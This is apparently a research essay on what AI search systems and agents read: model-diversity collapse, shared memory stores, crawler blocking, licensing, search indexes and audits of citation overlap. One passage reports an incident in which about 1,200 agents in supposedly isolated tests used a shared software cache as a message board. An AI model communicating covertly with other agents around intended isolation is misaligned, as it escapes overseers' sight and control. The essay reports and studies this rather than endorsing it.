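### Different models don't always end up in the same place

Using several models might slow the loop, since each would write to the store in its own way. The best evidence comes from retraining. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its own part and wrote new text. The researchers then pooled and shuffled this text, divided it among the copies again, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

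The models were tested on how well they predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first, because it had learned from all the data, but it got worse quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Over all ten rounds, a group of four did best on average, and the best group size rose as the rounds went on. Diversity helped more when the models were bigger, and it helped more than replacing a tenth of the model-written text with original text.

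Hodel and West measured the models' quality rather than the variety of their answers, and the models were tiny by current standards. The models also differed because they had learned from different text. Commercial models learn from much of the same text, as the overlap in their choice of references suggests, so a store that several of them share may gain less.

A study of conversation found no such benefit. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic or outside information. The agents could look up earlier parts of their conversation. They kept using new words, but what they said stayed close in meaning to where they started, and human discussions on Reddit about the same topics covered a wider range of ideas.

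The researchers tested 13 remedies, including groups with models from different companies and random disturbances every 30 rounds, but none reliably restored variety. Making the wording more random made things worse. In one model, the vocabulary grew about 36-fold while the variety of meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02 on the researchers' scale.

Kong and colleagues saw a similar slowdown when a single model kept reading its own output, so it can occur without discussion. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, attribute more of the effect to how agents interact. They had groups of agents write research proposals and found that groups with many connections between agents converged sooner. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the effective number of different ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Chen and colleagues recommend letting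 agents work independently for longer, which would also delay their reading of a common store.

Models that share a pool may converge only partly. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) tracked three small models in a pool where each generation built on the last. In one run without a dominant supplier, the gap between the two models furthest apart shrank only from 1.27 to 1.13 over five generations. All three moved toward the middle of the scale but remained clearly apart.

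The result also depends on which language model the agents use. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), agents on every model disagreed less after hearing from a mixed panel, but agents on some models converged much more than others. The behavior of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents fit a variant of DeGroot's averaging model in which people keep some attachment to their first opinion. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents drifted toward a common position, while Claude Sonnet 5 agents moved toward one end of the scale. Some of these patterns changed when the agents discussed a different issue.

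### When agents succeed only with a shared store

A shared store can also give agents information they could not get any other way. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to save notes. The agents had no indication that others existed or could read the notes. The researchers had in mind a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI tests used a shared software cache as a message board.

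Two of the four agents each had half of a problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the other had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither could see the other's number. Each saved its own result, looked at the notes again, found its partner's result and submitted the right answer.

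The researchers built two versions of the experiment and ran each 50 times. With a shared store, both GPT-6 Astra agents answered correctly in 49 runs of one version and 47 of the other. When each agent had a private store and the same instructions, they never both answered correctly.

Their success also depended on an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the agents succeeded together in one run of the first version and none of the second, mostly because they looked at the store only while it was empty. Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and several Gemini models failed because they seldom or never saved their half of the result, so their partners had nothing to find. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in nearly every run.

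The other two agents in each run had complete problems and didn't need the store. In the run described above, both saved their answers under the same name, and the second answer replaced the first. When the first agent looked, it found 77 where it had saved 52. It noted that the stored number was wrong and submitted 52, which was correct. It could check the number because it had the complete problem. The two agents with half a problem couldn't, so they had to trust whatever number they found.

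## Records of who decides what AI systems can read

In a simulation, the researchers decide what goes into the store. On the web, publishers, AI companies, index owners, engineers and the writers of digests share that decision. Some of their choices leave a public record, while others become known only when outsiders notice that the sources in AI answers have changed.

### Publishers that block crawlers

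A website can use a public file, robots.txt, to list the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) it wants to exclude, but compliance is voluntary. AI companies run different crawlers for different purposes, and a site can block some and admit others. For example, OpenAI's GPTBot collects text for training, while ChatGPT-User fetches a page in response to a user's request.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites. Of these sites, 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Among 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, 34.2% fully blocked it, with large differences by politics and quality.

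| News outlets | Share that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

These figures describe access for training. In every group, fewer outlets blocked ChatGPT-User, which looks up pages for users. The effect of blocking on the quality of training data is unclear. In FineWeb, a large public training dataset, the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. But the share of text that a scoring model rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

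*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) studied the crawlers that matter for retrieval across 8,082 news and media sites from 2022 through 2025 and found a similar pattern. Sites with high factual ratings made up 54.5% of the sample but between 85% and 97% of the sites that blocked each assistant. Centrist and left-of-center sites made up about half of the sample but at least 75% of the blocking sites. Both studies use the same organization's ratings, so any bias in those ratings would affect both.

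Publishers block some AI companies' crawlers far more than others'. By December 2025, 2,613 of the sites had blocked ChatGPT's retrieval crawlers at some point, and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity's. Only 484 had blocked Claude's and 271 Grok's. Claude may therefore be able to fetch an article that ChatGPT can't, which could make the two assistants' sources less alike.

Zhou and colleagues measured how blocking changed the supply by averaging the ratings of the sites still open to each assistant, weighted by each site's search traffic in 2022. For ChatGPT and Perplexity, the remaining supply became less factual and moved politically to the right. The pages people visited from Perplexity changed less in quality, becoming only slightly less factual over time and staying more factual than the pages people reached through ordinary search. Perplexity's ranking, or its users' choice of links, seems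 to have made up for part of the loss.

After a site blocked Perplexity, its visits from Perplexity fell by 46% to 48% relative to sites that had not blocked it. The two groups had followed similar trends before the block, so blocking probably caused the drop. Many of the lost visits went to other publishers of about the same size. When the traffic-weighted share of similar-sized publishers that blocked Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points, a site's own visits from Perplexity rose by about 52%. The increase was 17% when the comparison was with sites of similar factual quality, and 4% with sites of similar politics. Large publishers block most often, so other large publishers gained the most. But visits are an imperfect measure of what an assistant reads, because it can use a page without anyone clicking on the link.

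Blocking a crawler doesn't always keep a publisher's words out of answers either. In an older test, Columbia Journalism Review asked ChatGPT to identify the source of a quotation from a *New York Times* story about an endangered whale. ChatGPT credited a website that had plagiarized the whole article.

### Companies that license content

Some publishers allow only the crawlers of a company that pays them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several others allowed OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly excluded other crawlers. A license can therefore determine which companies' agents may read a newspaper.

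The Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* summarizes the most detailed account of this market, which is based on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing startups. The institute campaigns against monopolies and wants the law to require payment for content. The summary describes a market in which major AI companies have a few large deals with major publishers, a layer of marketplaces is growing, and most publishers receive nothing.

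*Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) reports that the large licensing deals are confidential and mostly go to publishers known nationally or globally. More than a dozen intermediaries, including startups such as TollBit and large firms such as Cloudflare and Microsoft, offer services like pay-per-use access. Local newspapers, non-English publishers and specialist outlets are almost absent from the market. Even publishers with deals negotiate without knowing how often AI systems use their work.

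A paid license seems to affect which companies can use a source more than how prominently they show it. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*, reports no difference in how OpenAI's index served licensed and unlicensed sites. According to Brookings, publishers with deals at first got more clicks from AI products, but that advantage had almost vanished by the end of 2025 as click-through rates collapsed for everyone.

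The institute also reports that the rate at which AI bots bypass voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months. Earlier studies cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed robots.txt, so other bots may account for much of the increase. Whichever bots are responsible, counts of blocked sites overstate how much text AI bots cannot collect.

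### Companies that own the indexes

Brave's claim to own one of three independent, global-scale indexes in the Western world leaves out a newer one, OpenAI's. *ChatGPT built its own search index* (Rudzki, 2026) reports that data ChatGPT sent to users' browsers between May 21 and July 21, 2026, labeled the source of each search result. Three of the four labels referred to outside services that scrape search results, and the fourth, "Labrador", referred to OpenAI's own index. Rudzki works for Peec AI, a company that sells advice on visibility in AI search, as do several of the other analysts who have studied the labels.

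Labrador was the main search source for 88.1% of the results in one dataset that Search Engine Land describes. Another Search Engine Land analysis found that only 1.5% of Labrador's pages appeared in Bing's top 20 for the same queries, so it is not a copy of Microsoft's index.

OpenAI relies on outside search results mainly for news. Resoneo (2026) examined 5,245 search extracts from 424 answers by the free version of ChatGPT. Labrador, OpenAI's own search engine, supplied 99.9% of the extracts for questions about stable facts and 97.6% for products, but only 52.6% for news, where Google supplied 46.1%. Resoneo inferred the source from the length of each extract, since the two engines cut text differently. OpenAI apparently gets these Google results from scrapers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in Google's antitrust trial that OpenAI had wanted to work with Google but Google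 had refused.

Google's assistant, Gemini, uses the Google Search index. It is less certain which indexes the other assistants use. In November 2026, *The New York Times* and three other newspapers sued Brave. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* that the two complaints name the same five customers for Brave's index of more than 30 billion pages.

| AI companies | Main known or alleged index | Basis |
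|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | Google's documentation |
| OpenAI | Labrador, plus scraped Google results for news | Outsiders' analysis of ChatGPT's data |
| Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere | Brave, possibly among others | The newspapers' complaints |

Three indexes may therefore supply much of what the best-known assistants read. Three is a minimum, because Microsoft and other companies also sell search data to AI developers, and an assistant can use several suppliers at once. Rudzki counts at least eight suppliers that ChatGPT uses besides its own index. Still, a user who checks Claude's answer against Grok's may be consulting Brave twice, so errors in the two answers may be correlated.

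The lawsuits also suggest that publishers can't fully control which AI systems use their articles. Websites usually block crawlers by name, and the newspapers allege that Brave has never disclosed the name of its crawler. If they are right, a publisher's articles could still reach Perplexity's users through Brave even if the publisher blocks Perplexity's crawler. This might be one reason blocking cut visits from Perplexity by only about half.

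*New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one test by the *Times*, Brave's service returned 1,291 of a story's 1,295 words. The *Times* says it alone owns more than 10 million registered works. The complaints accuse Brave of infringing copyright, helping readers get around paywalls and profiting from ads that replace the newspapers' own. Brave had not answered in court when Rijo wrote, so these are one side's allegations.

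Index owners also decide who may read their results. *Web search* (inference-bot, 2026), a fault report, describes a small cooperative whose chat assistant scraped several search engines. On November 11, 2026, Brave began hiding the destination addresses in its results to deter scrapers, and every citation the assistant took from Brave became a dead link. DuckDuckGo was returning challenge pages instead of results. The cooperative had to look for a new supplier, although no publisher had changed its rules.

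### Engineers who set the ranking: the case of Reddit

In August 2026, most citations of Reddit, a large discussion site, disappeared from ChatGPT's answers within days. This happened even though Reddit had licensed its data to both OpenAI and Google, reportedly for $60 million to $70 million each.

Klonick and DiResta take the measurements from Promptwatch, a company that tracks citations in AI answers. From July 18 through August 7, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations averaged a steady 3.83%. The share began to fall on August 8 and dropped below 1% on August 14. From August 14 through 17 it averaged 0.52%, a fall of 86%. More citations to other sites can't plausibly explain the drop, because total citations would have had to grow more than sevenfold while Reddit's count stayed the same.

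OpenAI has not explained the decline, so any account of its cause is a guess. On the day it began, ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into several searches (called "fanning out"). The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Ray (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, observed that ChatGPT was limiting these searches to particular sites already treated as trusted, and believes the purpose was to reduce spam. A list of preferred sites that left out Reddit would produce a sudden drop.

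The cause of an earlier drop is hard to determine from outside. In September 2025, Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell from roughly 10% to around 2%. Many analysts blamed Google, which had just stopped letting automated tools request 100 search results at once. Anyone who relied on scraped Google results could then see only the top 10 or 20, where Reddit might appear less often. The analytics company Semrush doubted that this explained the whole decline and suggested that OpenAI might also have deliberately rebalanced its sources. If the first explanation is right, a decision at Google changed what ChatGPT's users read, perhaps without OpenAI intending it.

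Promptwatch counts citations, so ChatGPT might still have read Reddit pages without citing them. The figures also don't show whether the answers got better or worse. Reddit contains many first-hand accounts that exist nowhere else, but also jokes, errors and hidden advertising.

### Editors who decide in public

Wikipedia also excludes sources, but its editors do so in public. In early 2017, editors of the English-language edition debated whether articles should cite the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper. They concluded that it was generally unreliable and should normally not be used as a reference. Anyone can read the proposal, the arguments on both sides and the closing editors' reasons. Editors can reopen such a decision, and people who disagree know where to object.

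A reader who finds that a fact has vanished from a Wikipedia article can look up on its history page who removed it and often why. Klonick and DiResta point out that this openness lets people contest even Wikipedia's failures and biases. Grokipedia, by contrast, stopped processing corrections without any announcement.

A public record doesn't make the decisions representative. The editors who debated the *Daily Mail* were a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's contributors, and volunteers choose which disputes to join. Most readers never open an article's history page, and an agent given only an extract from the article doesn't see the history. The record helps mainly because a few people do check it, and their corrections reach everyone who later reads the article.

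### When the law limits private selection

Courts faced a similar problem when newspapers depended on wire services. In the early 1940s, the Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. Its bylaws barred members from sharing its news with nonmembers and let them obstruct local competitors that wanted to join. If a member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay 10% of the total its established competitors had paid the agency since 1900.

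In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that these rules violated antitrust law. The agency argued that the First Amendment protected it from such a ruling. Justice Hugo Black answered that the amendment assumes the public needs "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources". He added that freedom to publish does not include freedom to combine to keep others from publishing. The Court found the bylaws illegal even though rival agencies existed. The dissenters thought those rivals gave newspapers enough choice, and feared that the ruling would open the way to government control of the press.

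The ruling left the agency free to choose its own stories, but forbade it to consider the effect on existing members' business when deciding whether to admit an applicant. More newspapers could then print the same dispatches, which might have made their national news more alike. But a newspaper with access to the wire could survive and add its own local reporting and opinions, so the Court protected diversity among publishers while accepting that they might share a source.

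Recent European rules for Google resemble that remedy. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* ended in July 2026 with a decision on how Google must share anonymized search data with eligible competitors, including AI chatbots that search the web. The data could help competitors build better indexes of their own, but it might also teach them to imitate Google's choices.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has focused on publishers. Brookings notes that publishers had no way to keep their work out of Google's AI products without harming their visibility in search. Under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI and explain how it uses that content. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also prohibits Google from ranking publishers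 lower in the rest of search for opting out. Google had until December 3, 2026, to comply, and three more months to provide controls over single pages. A separate CMA rule requires fair ranking, including in AI Overviews, and gives businesses a way to raise concerns.

If the British rule works, publishers will have more control, but agents may have less to read. Reliable publishers may well be the most likely to opt out, just as they are the most likely to block crawlers.

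### The case for private selection

Someone has to choose what AI agents read, because an agent can't read the whole web and much of it is junk. By Zhou and colleagues' measure, AI companies' private choices have not hurt quality. On a scale from 0 to 10, where lower is more factual, the sites that people visited from five AI assistants in 2025 averaged between 1.68 and 2.18, compared with 2.50 for ordinary search. However, visits from the assistants were more concentrated on a few sites.

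Secrecy also helps protect against spam, because spammers could write pages to fit a published ranking formula. Such pages are a particular risk for agents. Upstash, for example, worried about fake documentation that hides harmful code in a copy of a trusted guide. An engineer who finds many such pages may need to remove them within hours, without the weeks of public debate that a Wikipedia decision can take.

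Copyright also gives publishers a claim to private control. A newspaper that pays reporters to investigate a story has a reason to refuse access to a company that would give readers the results for free. If publishers couldn't refuse, some might stop producing the work, and every digest would have less to summarize. Anyone can see a refusal in robots.txt, unlike a secret change of ranking.

These are good reasons to keep a spam filter's details secret, but they don't explain why a company can't announce that it has sharply reduced its use of a major source. OpenAI could have confirmed that it had changed Reddit's ranking, and given a general reason, without revealing the formula.

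Another option is confidential inspection, in which auditors could examine a ranking change without showing it to spammers. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, after OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of its search function in the EU. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026), OpenAI has four months to meet extra obligations, including a yearly outside audit and data access for approved researchers who study systemic risks.

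### From a decision to its effect on answers

None of these records shows how much a particular decision changed what AI systems told their users. A robots.txt file can show that a newspaper blocks a crawler, but not whether an agent lost the only account of an event, found the same facts in another newspaper or a copy, or had already learned them in training.

The closest available evidence is a dataset, described by Search Engine Land, in which 11.6% of prompts switched their main search source when the analyst reran them. The pages in two runs had an average overlap of 0.273 when the source stayed the same and 0.149 when it changed. The choice of search source therefore seems to matter, but the pages varied a lot even when it stayed the same. The prompts that switched may also have been unusual, for instance because they concerned recent news, and two answers can cite different pages for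 the same facts.

A better test would be to ask the same model the same question twice, once with the old index or ranking and once with the new, and compare the claims in the answers. OpenAI can probably do this already. Rudzki found signs that it was comparing Labrador's results with scraped ones by showing each to different ChatGPT users, most visibly for shopping. Outsiders can no longer follow such tests in the same way, because the label identifying each result's source disappeared from ChatGPT's data on July 21.

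## Audits of the sources that AI search cites

Outsiders can rarely see how an AI company ranks sources, but they can see which sources its answers cite. Researchers audit AI search by asking several systems the same fixed list of questions, recording every source cited, and calculating how concentrated the citations are and how much the systems' sources overlap.

### How an audit works

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They took 432 questions on politics and health from a public collection of real conversations with AI search tools, and 280 on the environment from people who had used a climate chatbot. A program typed each question into the systems' public websites and saved the sources listed with the answer. The researchers avoided the versions that developers use because earlier studies had found that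 these respond differently. The 2,848 answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 websites, though 8.8% of the answers cited nothing.

An audit's results depend on which searches it uses. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending Google searches in spring 2026, more than half of them about sports, and got an AI Overview for 13.7%. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, got one for 51.5% of a representative sample of users' searches.

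Results also depend on what counts as one source. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) covers 131,514 citations. If a website's subdomains count as one site, 18.4% of sites received at least 80% of the citations. The figure is 21.0% if each subdomain counts separately.

An audit's results also depend on its date. ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell sharply in August 2026, so an audit made just before the drop would look quite different from one made two weeks later.

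### How concentrated the citations are

Allaham and Diakopoulos found a Gini index of 0.68 for the four systems together, where 0 means that every cited site received the same number of citations. The index was 0.65 for ChatGPT alone, 0.60 for Gemini, 0.56 for Perplexity and 0.49 for Copilot.

The 25 most-cited sites received only 23.8% of citations, and Wikipedia, the most cited, received 3.6%. The Gini index is still as high as 0.68, largely because 59.1% of sites received a single citation, which makes the other sites' counts large by comparison. If 75 sites receive one citation each and 25 receive nine each, the index is 0.5, although no site has more than 3% of the total.

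The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is less sensitive to sites cited only once. Dividing 1 by this index gives an effective number of sites, much like the effective number of opinions in a group. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a smaller audit of four systems, found effective numbers ranging from 42.5 sites for Google to 60.6 for ChatGPT.

Some systems rely heavily on a few sites. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten systems the same 120 questions, about half of them in Chinese, in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites received 70.8% of the citations from Wenxin, an assistant made by the Chinese search company Baidu, but only 20.5% of those from DeepSeek. Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao, alone received a fifth of Wenxin's citations.

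Ownership seems to explain part of this. Baidu's sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on the other systems. ByteDance's sites did about as well on its own assistant, Doubao. Similarly, Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI products retrieved Google-owned content more often than its ordinary search did. These companies therefore publish many of the sources they select. The preference may not be deliberate, since a company can probably index its own sites more easily than a rival's.

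### Comparison with ordinary search

Ordinary search results are concentrated too. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries on six AI search systems and on Google and Bing. The AI systems cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while ordinary search returned 10.3 links. Yet over all the queries, every AI system spread its citations slightly more evenly across sources than Google or Bing spread their links, as measured by the Gini index.

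The difference from both Google and Bing was statistically clear only for Gemini and Grok. These two systems were also the most likely to cite nothing, with no citations in about 38% of Gemini's answers and 82% of Grok's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the low citation counts contributed to the result, since a system that cites little has fewer chances to cite the same site again.

Xu and colleagues found a larger gap at Google, where the ten most common sites received 29.7% of the citations in AI Overviews, compared with 54.5% of the links on the first page of results for the same searches. Much of this gap comes from social media. Eleven platforms, including YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, accounted for half of the first-page links but 14.2% of the AI citations. The site counts may therefore exaggerate how narrow ordinary search is, because a platform like YouTube carries the views of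 many unrelated people.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected results from 243 countries. They found that AI search linked to the 1,000 most visited websites more often than ordinary search did, and to little-visited sites less often. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI systems favored less popular sites. The conflict may come from the products or questions the researchers chose, since the two studies used different queries, and Aral and colleagues concentrated on Google while Zhang and colleagues covered six AI systems.

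The result on popularity is consistent with a lower Gini index, since a system can spread its citations evenly over well-known sites. Aral and colleagues also compared the text that users saw and found less variety in AI results for every category of question. This remained true after they had a model paraphrase a sample of the texts to remove differences in writing style. A wide spread of sources therefore doesn't guarantee that users read a wide range of information.

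### Most systems cite different sources

Audits mostly find little overlap between the sources that different systems use. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four AI models with Google's top ten results on 1,000 requests to rank consumer products, such as laptops or airlines. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compares the two companies' results in Chinese and English. The table gives overlap as a Jaccard index, from 0 for no shared sources to 1 for identical sets.

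| Systems compared | Sources counted | Overlap | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pair among ten AI systems | Each system's 20 most-cited sites | 0.20 | Liu and colleagues |
| Google AI and Grok | Each system's 10 most-cited sites | 0.67 | Liu and colleagues |
| AI Overviews and ordinary Google search | Pages, for each question | 0.18 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Gemini and ordinary Google search | Pages, for each question | 0.16 | Grossman and colleagues |
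| AI Overviews and Gemini | Pages, for each question | 0.11 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Four AI models, each with Google's top ten | Sites, for each question | 0.04 to 0.15 | Chen and colleagues |
| Baidu and Google, both in Chinese | All sites | 0.03 | *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* |

An index of 0.20 for two lists of 20 sites means the lists share about seven sites. People who use different systems therefore see largely different parts of the web.

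The low figures for Google's three products are the most surprising, because the same company makes them all. Two systems can evidently use the same company's search technology and still cite different pages. If the same is true of the assistants that reportedly use Brave's index, their users may read fewer of the same pages than one would expect from the small number of indexes. Models given identical sets of papers tend to pick the same ones, so the differences between products probably arise earlier, when each system words its searches and gathers candidate pages.

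Other figures for Google look much higher. Xu and colleagues found that about 70% of the sites cited in an AI Overview also appeared on the first page of results. But they counted sites rather than pages, so two different articles from the same newspaper would count as a match. They also recorded about 32 links per search, while Grossman and colleagues recorded fewer than nine. When Xu and colleagues looked only at the top ten links, the share fell to 48%.

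*Scoring With the Engine* gives an especially low estimate of the overlap between systems' citations. Of the 528 pages that four systems cited between them, 96.4% were cited by only one. The overlap was lower than if each system had drawn its citations at random from all the pages the four cited for the same question. But each system chooses from a web far larger than that pool, so the low overlap doesn't mean that the systems avoid each other's sources.

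### Where sources overlap more

Google AI and Grok are an exception to the general pattern because they share eight of their ten most-cited sites. Both cited Reddit more than any other site.

Overlap also rises for little-known products. Chen and colleagues compared 108 questions about famous brands with 108 about more specialized ones, for example whether an Aeropress or a Chemex makes better coffee. For three of the four AI models, overlap with Google was 3 to 4 percentage points higher on the specialized questions. The models' sources were also more concentrated on certain review sites and discussion threads, and overlap between the models rose by about one percentage point. These increases are small, but they fit the case of the collapsed bridge that had only one inquiry. When few people have written about a subject, using a different AI system doesn't add many sources.

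An earlier study by the same team, *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found much more overlap for some products. A GPT model with web search and Google shared over half of their top ten sites for electric cars, but almost none for local IT support. The study divided the number of shared sites by ten, which gives higher figures than the Jaccard index (50% rather than 33% for five shared sites). Even so, the overlap for electric cars is far above the 4% that the later study found for GPT-4o on similar questions, so the figures seem to depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

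Changing the language of a query can change the sources about as much as changing the search company. Google's results in Chinese and English had an overlap of only 0.034, about the same as the overlap between Google's and Baidu's results in Chinese. In the language tests in *Generative Engine Optimization*, however, Claude often cited the same sites whichever language the question was in, while the GPT model cited almost entirely different sites when the language changed. A Japanese user of Claude may therefore get much the same sources as an American user.

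These comparisons are all between different products or languages, but shared digests are a greater concern when many agents use the same service. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) provide some evidence in *Ask Again*. In July 2026, they sent each of 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. The sites in two Perplexity answers to the same question had an average overlap of 0.85, compared with 0.54 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini. So a thousand Perplexity users who ask the same question may see nearly the same sites, even though a ChatGPT user sees others.

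Assistants can cite different sources and still rely on the same evidence. If one assistant cites a newspaper in Ohio and another cites one in Texas, the overlap is zero, even if both newspapers printed the same Associated Press report.

### The same sites but different answers

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also tested whether answers that cite the same sites are alike. Their questions called for lists, such as five robot vacuum cleaners for apartments with pets. They compared the lists using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a list:

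RBO = 0.3 × (A₁ + 0.7A₂ + 0.7²A₃ + …)

A₁ is 1 if the two lists have the same first item and 0 otherwise. A₂ is the share of the top two items that the lists have in common, A₃ the share of the top three, and so on. Past the end of the lists, the measure keeps agreement at its last level. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Two lists of three items that differ only in the order of the first two score 0.70. If they agree on the first two items and differ on the third, they score 0.84.

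Two answers from the same system to the same question scored 0.69 on average and named a different first item 32% of the time. Answers from different systems scored 0.51. The gap was largest for open-ended questions, but the systems also disagreed on some factual questions. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time. Perplexity never mentioned it and named the same three other sports in all 100 of its answers.

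Citing the same sites made little difference to the score. Among pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same search query, those that cited the same sites scored 0.819 and those that cited different sites scored 0.774. This gap of 0.045 is about a third of the gap between the two three-item examples above.

Even this may overstate the effect of the sources, because the averages combine different questions. A question with an obvious answer may produce the same sites and the same list every time, without one causing the other. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, the correlation between shared sites and similar answers was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.10 for Perplexity and 0.06 for Gemini.

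These results suggest that agents with the same sources don't always give the same answer. They are weaker evidence about shared digests, because two answers that cite the same site may draw on different pages, while every reader of a digest gets the same words. The paired answers also came from the same system, which may be why they were fairly similar even when the cited sites differed.

Some of the variation is also just reordering. In about four in ten pairs with different first items, each list contained the other's first item further down. A user who asks ChatGPT twice may therefore get the same recommendations in a different order.

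### Cited pages that AI wrote

Many of the sources in these audits may be AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, on the 19,154 pages in their audit whose text they could extract. It classified about 16% of the pages as AI-written or likely to be. The share ranged from about 7% of ChatGPT's sources to 28% of Copilot's.

The researchers first tested Pangram on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent AI models, and it classified all of them correctly. They then tested it on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. Pangram missed 31% of these, and a second detector, GPTZero, missed 30%. The two detectors gave different results for 19 of the articles. A detector's result for a single web page is therefore much less reliable than the first test suggests.

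If Pangram also missed 31% of the AI-written pages in the main audit, their true share would be about 23% rather than 16%. But nobody confirmed that AI had written all 105 articles, so Pangram's real miss rate may be lower.

False alarms are a smaller problem, at least on texts like those in the first test. Pangram flagged none of the 200 human texts in that test, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below 1.5%. A rate of 1.5% would account for about 240 of the 3,056 flagged pages. However, those human texts all dated from before 2022, and Pangram may do worse on newer pages that people wrote themselves and then corrected for grammar with AI.

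AI-written pages may be accurate, but they make it harder to judge how diverse the cited sources are. Only 2.9% of them came from the 25 most-cited sites. The rest were on less-cited sites, which make the citations look widely spread. If a few language models wrote many of those sites' pages, the pages may share errors or omissions that a count of websites wouldn't reveal. Factually, one of the sites with the most flagged pages, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so an assistant that cites it may be summarizing another AI system's summary.

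AI search may favor AI-written pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a study by Kakimov and colleagues of Google searches on subjects such as health and money. AI Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for each document's search ranking. In Druck and Smith's simulations, by contrast, the model strongly favored pages it had written itself but only slightly favored other AI-written pages.

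### Pages cited and pages read

The pages an AI search system cites may differ from the pages it read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating citations as a complete record of retrieval. It discusses a study by Strauss and colleagues that distinguished the pages a system apparently visited from those it cited. Liu and colleagues mention the reverse problem, in which a system cites a page but makes little use of it.

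The cited pages don't account for everything in AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues compared 98,020 claims in the Overviews with the full text of the cited pages. They found no support in any cited page for 7.0% of the claims, and cited pages contradicted another 2.7%. The unsupported claims may have come from the model's memory or from pages that Google didn't cite. Some came from live data, such as weather forecasts that had changed by the time the researchers checked. The researchers also didn't read social media pages, which might have supported some of the claims.

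Many pages can also support the same answer. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how agents choose citations, 76% of the 1,465 documents gathered for 128 questions contained an answer. Two agents could read the same documents and cite different ones, or read different documents and learn the same fact. Agents whose citations overlap little may therefore still have read many of the same documents or learned much of the same information.

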